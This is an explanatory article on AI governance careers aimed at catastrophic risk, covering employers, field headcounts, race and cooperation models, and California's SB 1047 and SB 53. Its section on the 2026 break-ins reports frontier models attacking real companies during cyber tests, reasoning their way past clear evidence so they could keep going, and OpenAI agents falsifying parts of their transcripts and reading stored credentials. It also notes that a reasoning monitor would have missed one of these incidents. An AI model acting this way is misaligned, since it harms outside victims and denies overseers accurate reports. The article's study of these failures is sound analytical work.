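# AI governance as a career: policy, company and international work on catastrophic risk

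## What is AI governance work, and who does it?

AI governance means the laws, policies, institutions, company rules and agreements that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, together with the work of making and applying them. For example, California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the companies that train the largest AI models to keep a written safety framework and report incidents. Someone had to draft that law, staff at each company have to comply with it, and state officials have to read the reports. *A summary of current work in AI governance* quotes a broader definition by the researcher Matthijs Maas, which also includes norms, politics and the study of all these things.

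Much of the field has nothing to do with catastrophe. The rest deals with catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. The cause could be misuse, an accident, or an AI system acting against its developers' intentions. An example of misuse is a small group designing a pathogen with a chatbot's help and releasing it. *A summary of current work in AI governance*, from mid-2023, describes other routes to catastrophe. An AI system might deceive its overseers and take power. Companies and states might gradually hand decisions to machines until nobody could take them back. A dictatorship might use AI surveillance to stay in power permanently, or a race for the technology might start a war between great powers. It was an open question in 2023 which of these was the main danger. The answer matters for governance work because a rule that hinders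 bioterrorists may do nothing to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

Technical alignment addresses part of the problem directly, through research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Suppose a coding model learns to pass its tests by editing them instead of fixing the program. An alignment researcher would look for a change in training that stops this behavior. Someone in governance would ask whether the company has to tell anyone and who has the authority to hold back the release.

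Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so the first laws used compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. These thresholds have become less useful because, as Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC*, a December 2026 column, training computation is a poor guide to what a model can do.

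An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with a set of prompts. The prompts produced attack plans that the office verified as feasible and harmful to national security and the economy, Zweifel-Keegan reports. Senator Maggie Hassan, who commissioned the tests, is now planning hearings on them. Technical results in this field commonly become political questions like this, and people then have to write rules.

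### Two professions with one name

"AI governance" is also the name of an occupation with quite different concerns. A bank that buys an AI system to screen loan applications needs someone to check whether the system treats some applicants unfairly, whether customers' data may lawfully go into it, and who is responsible for its mistakes. The basic routine, according to Houlihan's *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, is that each use of AI should have a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support its approval.

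In its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the main membership body for this occupation, describes AI governance at Boston Consulting Group. Before a project starts, the firm's consultants outline its likely risks and the safeguards it would need. If the project goes ahead, specialists in engineering, information security, data protection and law carry out a full impact assessment and enter the results in a shared tool. A council of senior executives reviews high-risk uses, including any that may involve children.

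In spring 2024, the IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories for the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025). Of the respondents' organisations, 77% were working on AI governance, as were close to 90% of those that already used AI. A privacy association's survey tends to reach organisations that already care about these issues, so the 77% is probably too high for businesses in general. Privacy departments led the work in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance in another 22%, and IT in 17%. The teams were mostly small. 64% of respondents thought their budget fell short of the task, and only 10 of 671 expected to need no more AI governance staff in the coming year.

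AI governance work pays well. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025), based on more than 1,600 responses to an IAPP survey in spring 2025, gives median pay of $151,800 for people who worked only on AI governance and $169,700 for those who combined it with privacy. The occupation is still being defined. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, which the IAPP published in September 2026, draws on job profiles from January to July of that year and sorts the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance.

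People who work on catastrophic risk study the model itself and the conduct of the company that trains it. A privacy officer at a bank can refuse to buy a model or limit how staff use it, but has little say over whether it could help someone build a weapon. The two occupations do overlap, increasingly in law. The EU's AI Act puts duties on organisations that use AI in sensitive settings, and its highest tier of rules for general-purpose models applies to frontier developers. The association's members therefore read about both, and Zweifel-Keegan's column for them is largely about frontier models.

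The methods also overlap. Respondents to the 2024 survey expected to need more red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and frontier developers and testing institutes use the same technique. Risk assessment, incident reporting and auditing also carry over. One of the association's seven case studies is Cohere, a company that trains its own language models. Someone who has spent years checking privacy claims against a company's records has much of the skill needed to check its safety claims, but would still have to learn what dangerous capabilities look like and how a test can miss them.

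### The employers

People work on catastrophic risk in very different kinds of organisation. The table gives one typical task and product for each kind. It mentions frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them.

| Employer | Examples | A typical task | A typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
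| Legislatures and ministries | US Congress; California's legislature and governor's office | Settle which developers a bill covers and what they must disclose | A bill or statute |
| Testing institutes and regulators | UK AI Security Institute (AISI); US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); European AI Office | Test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, or check a developer's filings | An evaluation report, or guidance on compliance |
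| AI companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Judge whether test results permit a release under the company's own rules | A frontier safety framework |
| Auditors | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models; the AI auditors that California regulates | Compare a company's safety claims with the evidence | An audit or review report |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI); Future of Life Institute | Work out a policy option and put it to officials or the public | A policy brief or an open letter |
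| International bodies | OECD, United Nations | Find wording that states with different interests will accept | Shared principles |

Most of these employers can be occupied by a single issue at once. In November 2026, METR warned that public evidence could not rule out AI drastically accelerating AI research within a couple of years. That same month, a group of experts convened by California's governor recommended that developers report how far they have automated their research, with a role for the state's auditors. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nathaniel Moran wrote a federal bill that would require such reports every quarter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own list of rules, and the company committed to letting independent evaluators in. Zweifel-Keegan describes all of this in one column. If the bill became law, staff at each developer would have to write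 the reports, and officials in a new Commerce Department office would have to interpret them.

The employers also differ in how directly they influence decisions. A think tank can spend a year on a proposal that no legislator takes up. An official or a company's policy lead may have two days to settle a definition that then binds an industry, and usually has to rely on whatever analysis already exists.

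### How many people do this work?

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated in September 2025 that about 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one) worked on "non-technical AI safety", which covers governance, policy and advocacy. That was up from his estimate of about 100 for 2022. The technical side grew from roughly 300 to 600 over the same period. These figures are the best available, but they come from one person's spreadsheet.

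McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to look for organisations, then visited their websites. For each one, McAleese consulted the team page, LinkedIn and the organisation's publications, estimated what share of the staff worked on AI safety, and wrote down a number, a final step McAleese describes as an intuitive guess.

The published figures differ slightly, though not enough to affect a rounded total. The text gives 49 non-technical organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table beneath it has 45 rows that add up to 489. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the text and table both give 45 and 489. Readers there named missing organisations and McAleese promised to add them, so McAleese most likely updated the text later but not the table.

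The growth rate is less reliable. McAleese fitted a straight line to the yearly totals and reported growth of about 30% a year, although a straight line has no constant percentage rate. Compound growth over the whole period does average 30% a year, since the table has 10 FTEs at organisations that existed in 2010 and 489 in 2025. But growing from 100 people in 2022 to 500 three years later would take about 71% a year. At 30%, the 100 would have become about 220.

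Part of the increase must therefore come from a longer list of organisations. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs in the table. Some of them have hired since then, and the 2022 count presumably missed others, but the data don't show how much each effect contributed. The charts don't show this either, because they plot every organisation at its 2025 size from the year it was founded. McAleese conceded to a reader that this makes the early totals too high.

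The total may be too high, because some entries seem to include people who work on other topics. The table lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there replied that the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of that number work on the risks in question, which would cut the entry to about six. The same researcher suspected similar inflation at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London.

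The governance table seems to undercount more than it overcounts. It lists three Western government bodies, the European AI Office (50 FTEs), AISI (25) and CAISI (10), but has no row for parliamentary staff, the OECD or the United Nations. A congressional aide who works full-time on frontier AI bills is therefore not counted. The table also omits RAND, a large American policy institute whose researchers were writing about AI and nuclear war in 2018. Anthropic has 40 people in the technical table and none in the governance table. One commenter, a safety researcher in academia, objected that the exercise measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and McAleese agreed.

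The estimate also depends a good deal on whether evaluation counts as governance. McAleese counts METR, the evaluation company Apollo Research and 50 of AISI's staff as technical. Governments and companies use much of their work directly in making decisions, and counting them as governance would add 100 FTEs. Overall, 500 is more likely to be too low than too high for the profession that the table of employers describes, perhaps by a few hundred.

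Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026. Extending the 30% growth rate would give about 650 by September of that year, but this is only an extrapolation. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested in March that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. That suggestion relies on a rough estimate of how AI companies staff their safety roles, and it is hard to reconcile with McAleese's total of 1,100 for technical and non-technical work together. Either way, AI governance work on catastrophic risk is a tiny field compared with the other profession called AI governance. In the IAPP's 2024 survey alone, some 500 respondents reported that their organisation was working on AI governance, about as many people as McAleese found in all governance work on catastrophic risk.

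### From academic groups to a profession

In the 2010s the field consisted of a few academic groups and their donors. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from 2012 and the Leverhulme Centre from 2016. In 2018 Allan Dafoe published a research agenda for AI governance, and GovAI was founded. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, followed in 2019. Much of the early work was strategy research on when advanced AI might arrive, what China could build, and whether militaries would take an interest. As late as 2022, McAleese found only 45 researchers who listed AI governance as a field on Google Scholar. *A summary of current work in AI governance* described a field that in mid-2023 still relied mostly on private philanthropy, when very little regulation existed and half a dozen companies made nearly all the important decisions.

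Governments then began to hire. Britain and the United States set up their testing institutes in 2023, and the European AI Office followed in 2024. Twenty of the 45 organisations in McAleese's table date from 2023 or later. California's politicians fought over a first frontier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and enacted SB 53 a year later, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws. Each law gave developers duties that their staff had to carry out. By 2025 more than 300 researchers listed AI governance on Google Scholar. In 2023 the overview still described model evaluation as a comparatively new area, but by the end of 2026 California was regulating AI auditors and Anthropic had announced three levels of access for independent evaluators.

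## Would solving technical alignment make governance unnecessary?

Governance would still be necessary if researchers found a reliable method of technical alignment. Such a method would remove a large part of the danger, including the scenario in which an AI deceives its overseers and takes power, but developers would still have to apply it. Doing so takes time and money, so a company that applies the method can fall behind one that doesn't. The method also offers no protection against a model built without it.

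*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, describes the costs of developing AI carefully. A careful developer pays for better data, more testing and sometimes new research. It may have to accept a weaker product or give up a profitable one, and it reaches the market later.

Public examples from 2026 show that safety work can take time and computing power without making models more capable. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company then delayed its frontier training runs, locked away one model's weights and devoted significantly more computing power to monitoring. After similar incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs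 that its models had reached the internet.

A company with no rivals would pay for safety testing as long as an accident would cost it more. If a rival is close behind, a month of testing also gives that rival a month to win over customers and researchers. If one company cuts its testing to gain time, the other has a reason to do the same.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety means a lower score. The team with the highest score wins. Whatever precautions the other teams took, the winner's AI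 works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is small, a mediocre team can overtake a better one by dropping precautions.

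Every team in this model can choose complete safety. Alignment is therefore already solved in the model, and all the danger comes from what teams must give up to be safe.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 have chosen the same *s*, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team lowers its *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it also loses ε/2. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(2*e*), which is 1/2 here. For *n* teams, *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

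Both teams thus settle on a safety level of 0.5, where 1 is complete safety, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team has an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that cut its safety to 0.4 would win about 60% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.238. Raising its safety to 0.6 would also lower its payoff, to 0.243. So neither team gains by changing its safety level alone, although both would get 0.5 if they agreed on complete safety.

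The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases with µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At µ = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

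Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that competition is safest when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When all the teams know each other's strength, the leader moves just fast enough to keep the runner-up from competing, which leaves little room for safety if the gap between them is narrow.

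The model also gives a way to estimate the value of technical research. If research halved the amount by which each unit of caution lowers a team's score, the score would become *c* − *s*/2, which is equivalent to doubling µ in the original race. For two hostile teams that each know their own capability, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 33%. That is a large benefit, but the remaining risk would persist even though either team could choose complete safety.

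Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes one race with one winner, but Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market late often do better, partly because they can copy the leader's research. They also think AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. The events of 2026 fit a perpetual race better, since AI models from four companies broke into outside systems within months of one another and the companies kept competing. A perpetual race gives developers a chance to learn from near misses, which the teams in the model never get, but developers are still under pressure to hurry as long as being ahead is worth something.

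The model also leaves out everything that might reward caution, such as customers who avoid unreliable products, courts and regulators. But it assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers can take far more risk than they meant to, as OpenAI and Anthropic both found.

The result about knowledge concerns what teams know about each other's *capabilities*, so it gives no reason to keep safety measures secret. A company that can see its rival taking precautions may feel less need to cut its own.

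### When rivals cooperate on safety

Askell and colleagues studied how companies might escape such a race. Call the value to a company of both sides being careful A, of being careful alone B, of cutting corners while the other is careful C, and of both cutting corners D. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, then care pays when

*p*A + (1 − *p*)B > *p*C + (1 − *p*)D.

The five conditions that favour cooperation follow from this. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other (high *p*), gain a lot from shared caution (high A), lose little by being careful alone (B not too low), gain little by exploiting a careful rival (low C), and would all do badly if everyone cut corners (low D).

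Suppose, using invented numbers, that each company gets 8 if both are careful (A), 3 if both cut corners (D), 9 if it alone cuts corners (C) and 0 if it alone is careful (B). Both would prefer 8 to 3, but each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so no amount of trust is enough to make them careful. If a government imposes a penalty of 2 for cutting corners, being careful is the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. With a penalty of 4, being careful is better even if the company expects its rival to cut corners. But if inspectors catch only half of the companies that cut corners, a penalty of 4 is equivalent to a penalty of 2, and trust matters again.

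Companies can improve some of these conditions themselves by sharing safety research or being open about their plans, but industries that regulate themselves have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body with Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but regulation and liability make unsafe products expensive for them, which is probably why they don't race to the bottom on safety.

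The analysis simplifies the real situation. Companies can be more or less careful, it is often unclear whether a company has broken an agreement, and a developer may cut corners without realising it.

### Five developers and one safeguard

Even developers who intend to be careful will make mistakes. Suppose five developers each have a 0.9 probability of applying a safeguard properly, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If each succeeds with probability 0.99, it is 0.95. Developers also have to repeat the work for every new model. Over six generations, the five developers must apply safeguards 30 times, and even at 0.99 the chance that they succeed every time is only 0.74.

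This is why people in governance spend so much time on dull work such as checklists and inspections. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 may require no new science.

The probabilities change if the failures share a cause. Suppose all five developers use the same contractor, which has a 5% chance of an error that defeats everyone's safeguard, while each developer's overall success rate stays at 0.9. The chance that all five succeed rises to 0.72, because failures tend to happen together. But the chance that all five fail also rises, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20. The shared contractor therefore makes the world somewhat safer if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, but much more dangerous if the world depends on careful developers to contain the damage done by a careless one.

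### The break-ins of 2026

Developers test how well their models can hack, usually with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure what the model can do, they turn off some of the public version's safeguards. Keeping the model off the internet is then essential, but this separation failed repeatedly in 2026.

Most of the known cases began with a fault in the test procedure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude was told it had no internet access, though a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, checked every connection beforehand or monitored the runs live. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed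 to attack. In August, Meta blamed a similar error by Irregular for an incident of its own, CTV News reported. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular.

OpenAI's case was different because its models broke out of the company's own test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, but there were procedural faults here too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and most of the tasks the agents discussed while working together were among those 198. OpenAI had given the agents no safe way to give up. A team at the company had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July did not grasp its significance. They had the affected software rebuilt, and testing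 resumed.

The models' behavior was a separate problem. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems installed it. In July, Anthropic judged that its three incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It changed its mind in September, after researchers restarted the run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

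Other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. An internal Anthropic model stopped once it realised its target was real, though in most reruns it kept attacking. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some did so despite recognising that it was outside their task, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

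In Anthropic's cases, either a properly sealed test or a better-behaved model would have prevented the harm. When Britain's AISI tested Mythos 5, it deliberately gave the model internet access, so there was no sealed test as a backup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. Better alignment would clearly have helped in all of these tests, if developers had applied it to experimental models as well as to products.

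The incidents also support the arithmetic. The three that Anthropic first found involved only six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, but outsiders still suffered real break-ins. The failures were not independent, since the same contractor was involved at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some remedies already existed. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents, but they were not running during the tests.

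### Why rules depend on technical work

Governance depends on technical research just as much. In the example with penalties, the government must be able to tell careful companies from careless ones. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who cannot judge how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient.

Anthropic audited Mythos 5 before releasing it, but the audit did not reveal misalignment this severe, so a law against releasing models that attack real systems would probably not have stopped the release. Better tests are hard to build. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet, so a regulator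 would struggle to set a passing score. Anthropic says that designing tests that give a representative picture of how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

Monitoring and security matter for the same reason. One kind of monitor at Anthropic, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents at OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's intrusion-detection tool. METR found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. Investigators who rely on a company's logs need engineers to make those logs trustworthy. The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to record such incidents systematically and has documented dozens more across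 all the major developers.

### What alignment would leave open

An AI that does what its developer wants can still do harm if the developer, or someone else who controls it, wants something harmful. In September 2026, Google's security researchers described a criminal who had built a team of AI agents from a coding chatbot and a set of instructions. The agents stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours, fixing technical problems without human help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The system worked as the attacker intended. Developers can train models to refuse such requests, but somebody has to make sure that every developer does. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its own models' hacking abilities before long.

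Successful alignment could also concentrate power. Askell and colleagues note that a company far ahead of its competitors might use its AI to undermine them or seize resources. In the extreme case, it could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. An obedient AI would make this easier, because the company's leaders would not have to worry about losing control of it. Technical research cannot settle who should be allowed to give such a system orders, or what should happen to people who lose their jobs to it.

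### Reasons for doubt

Some people would still put nearly all the effort into alignment research because they see it as the main bottleneck. No law can make a company use a method that nobody has invented. Anthropic could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training data, so a regulator could hardly have told it what to fix. In the race model, too, the risk falls a great deal when safety is easier to achieve.

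This is a good argument for funding research, but many of the failures in the 2026 incidents could have been prevented without new discoveries. OpenAI's staff had seen a warning sign about eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. Anthropic and Irregular could have checked the internet connections. Research also takes time, and competition affects how much time there is. Anthropic supports coordinated, verifiable pacing of frontier development, partly so that safety research can keep up, and no company can arrange that alone.

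Another objection is that governments are too slow and know too little to help. AI companies can move to friendlier countries, and a badly designed rule can increase the danger. The AISI incident strengthens this objection, because one of the best-informed government bodies in the field ran a test in which the model misbehaved on the live internet. At Anthropic and OpenAI, company staff rather than regulators discovered what the companies' models had done.

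The companies were not quick either. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found incidents that went back months. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Google's incidents took place in May and became public in September through a newspaper report. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) describes the gap as months of silence.

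Governments also have powers that outside experts lack. METR investigated OpenAI by invitation, and OpenAI set the period covered and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. It stands by its findings but admits that some drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. A legal right of access for investigators would remove much of that worry, and officials could enforce it without understanding neural networks. The objection is stronger against detailed technical rules, which can go out of date before they take effect.

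Finally, companies may already have good commercial reasons to be safe. Customers prefer reliable products, accidents damage reputations, and victims can sue. Askell and colleagues accept this and add that many people in these companies care about more than profit. Some evidence from 2026 supports this view. OpenAI accepted delays to its most important training runs, and Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

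These incentives work best when customers can see the danger and suffer the harm themselves. Here, the victims included Hugging Face and companies that had merely installed a Python package, and customers could not have known about the faults beforehand. Both companies made their most visible changes after the break-ins. Changes made after a catastrophe would come too late, and the threat of lawsuits adds little incentive to act earlier, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

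## What do people who make AI law and policy do?

Penalties for careless developers and rights of access for investigators take effect only once someone has written them into law. Politicians make the final decision, but they deal with dozens of subjects, so they rely on staff to tell them what a bill would do. These staff do most of the daily work of AI policy.

### Congress and the White House

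Each member of the US Congress has a personal staff, and one aide may cover AI along with several other subjects. The aide briefs the member before votes, drafts questions for hearings and suggests amendments. Committee staff specialise more. According to *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, they are more deeply involved in writing legislation and usually have more influence on AI policy. Lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn policy into statutory language.

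Committee staff also prepare members to question officials. Before Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified in July 2026, the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gave members 14 pages of background, including a request to raise the budget of CAISI, the federal testing institute, to $27 million. Members who read the briefing could ask whether that was enough.

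Staff cannot vote a bill down, but they advise people who can stop one. A committee chair can decline to schedule it, and party leaders can keep it off the floor. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The appropriations committees can also deny an agency the money to carry out a law that has already passed.

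In the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on all areas of science, including AI. It has 33 full-time positions and a budget of about $8 million. The National Security Council coordinates the defence and intelligence agencies. The Office of Management and Budget has the most power to block agencies' plans, because it reviews their budget requests and their major regulations before publication.

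Political appointees at the agencies set the direction and approve the rules, and they leave when the administration changes. Career civil servants, who stay on, draft the rules, read the public comments and brief the appointees. They can't veto a rule, but an appointee who ignores their analysis risks losing in court, because judges can strike down a rule that an agency hasn't properly justified.

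### State capitals, London and Brussels

State governments have similar jobs but fewer staff, and they move faster. In California, committee staff called consultants publish an analysis of each bill and often write the amendments that the committee demands. The governor's aides negotiate with a bill's author and advise the governor on whether to sign it.

British government departments write nearly all the bills that become law. For AI, policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology work out what a bill should do, and the department's lawyers send instructions to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the text. Special advisers, who are political appointees, tell the minister whether the bill is worth the political trouble. Parliamentary committee staff write inquiry reports and brief MPs, but a government with a majority can usually ignore their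 work.

In the EU, only the European Commission can formally propose most laws, so its officials write the first draft, as they did for the AI Act. In the European Parliament, assistants and political group advisers draft amendments for the rapporteur, the member in charge of the bill. Diplomats from the member states draft amendments in the Council. Parliament and Council must agree on one text before it becomes law.

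### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's frontier AI law took two attempts. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and advocacy groups officially sponsored it. An early version, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to review yearly certifications from developers. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members that the bill covered models costing at least $100 million in computing power to train, and that no such model was yet known to exist.

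Company policy staff then worked on the text. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, and in August the Assembly's amendments removed the new division and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The legislature passed the bill, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics still objected to its new liability for harms, its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and its rule that cloud companies identify their customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

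Newsom then turned to academics and think-tank researchers. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led a group that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its principle was "trust but verify". Companies would decide how to manage their risks and disclose what they did, and outsiders would have ways to check.

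Wiener already had a smaller bill in progress, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025. In July, Wiener drew on the experts' report to add disclosure duties for the largest AI companies, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The unanimous Senate vote preceded that change, so it is weak evidence of support for frontier regulation. The Assembly vote on the expanded bill in September was 45–7, according to the legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*.

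Committee consultants added an important provision to SB 53 requiring yearly outside audits. The audits would start in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the committee's analysis of the bill. The requirement was removed over the summer, and Newsom signed the final bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
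|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a frontier safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
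| Maximum penalty | For serious violations, 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation thus fell from $10 million to $1 million.

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers" with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must review their framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule,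 they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face penalties, and only the attorney general can sue for them. According to the legislature's summary of the bill, the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders will therefore mostly have to rely on the anonymised annual reports that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 2027.

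### Applying the law in 2026

The break-ins of 2026 show how much the duty to report an incident can depend on the law's definitions. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package is not known to have hurt anyone, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report it on that ground. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that falsified parts of their transcripts might qualify, but a lawyer could argue either side. SB 1047 would more likely have covered both cases, because it counted incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm even if nobody was injured.

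The people who apply the law have many such questions to settle. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, lists questions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. It also says California needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

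The people answering these questions work in ordinary state agencies. Emergency managers, who usually handle fires and earthquakes, receive the incident reports. Lawyers for the attorney general decide whether a company has broken its own framework. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. It has sought a mid-career AI expert to help as a fellow for about a year, according to an advertisement on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. The fellowship pays $90,000 to $110,000, and its duties include summarising comments from interested parties and contributing to reports for the legislature.

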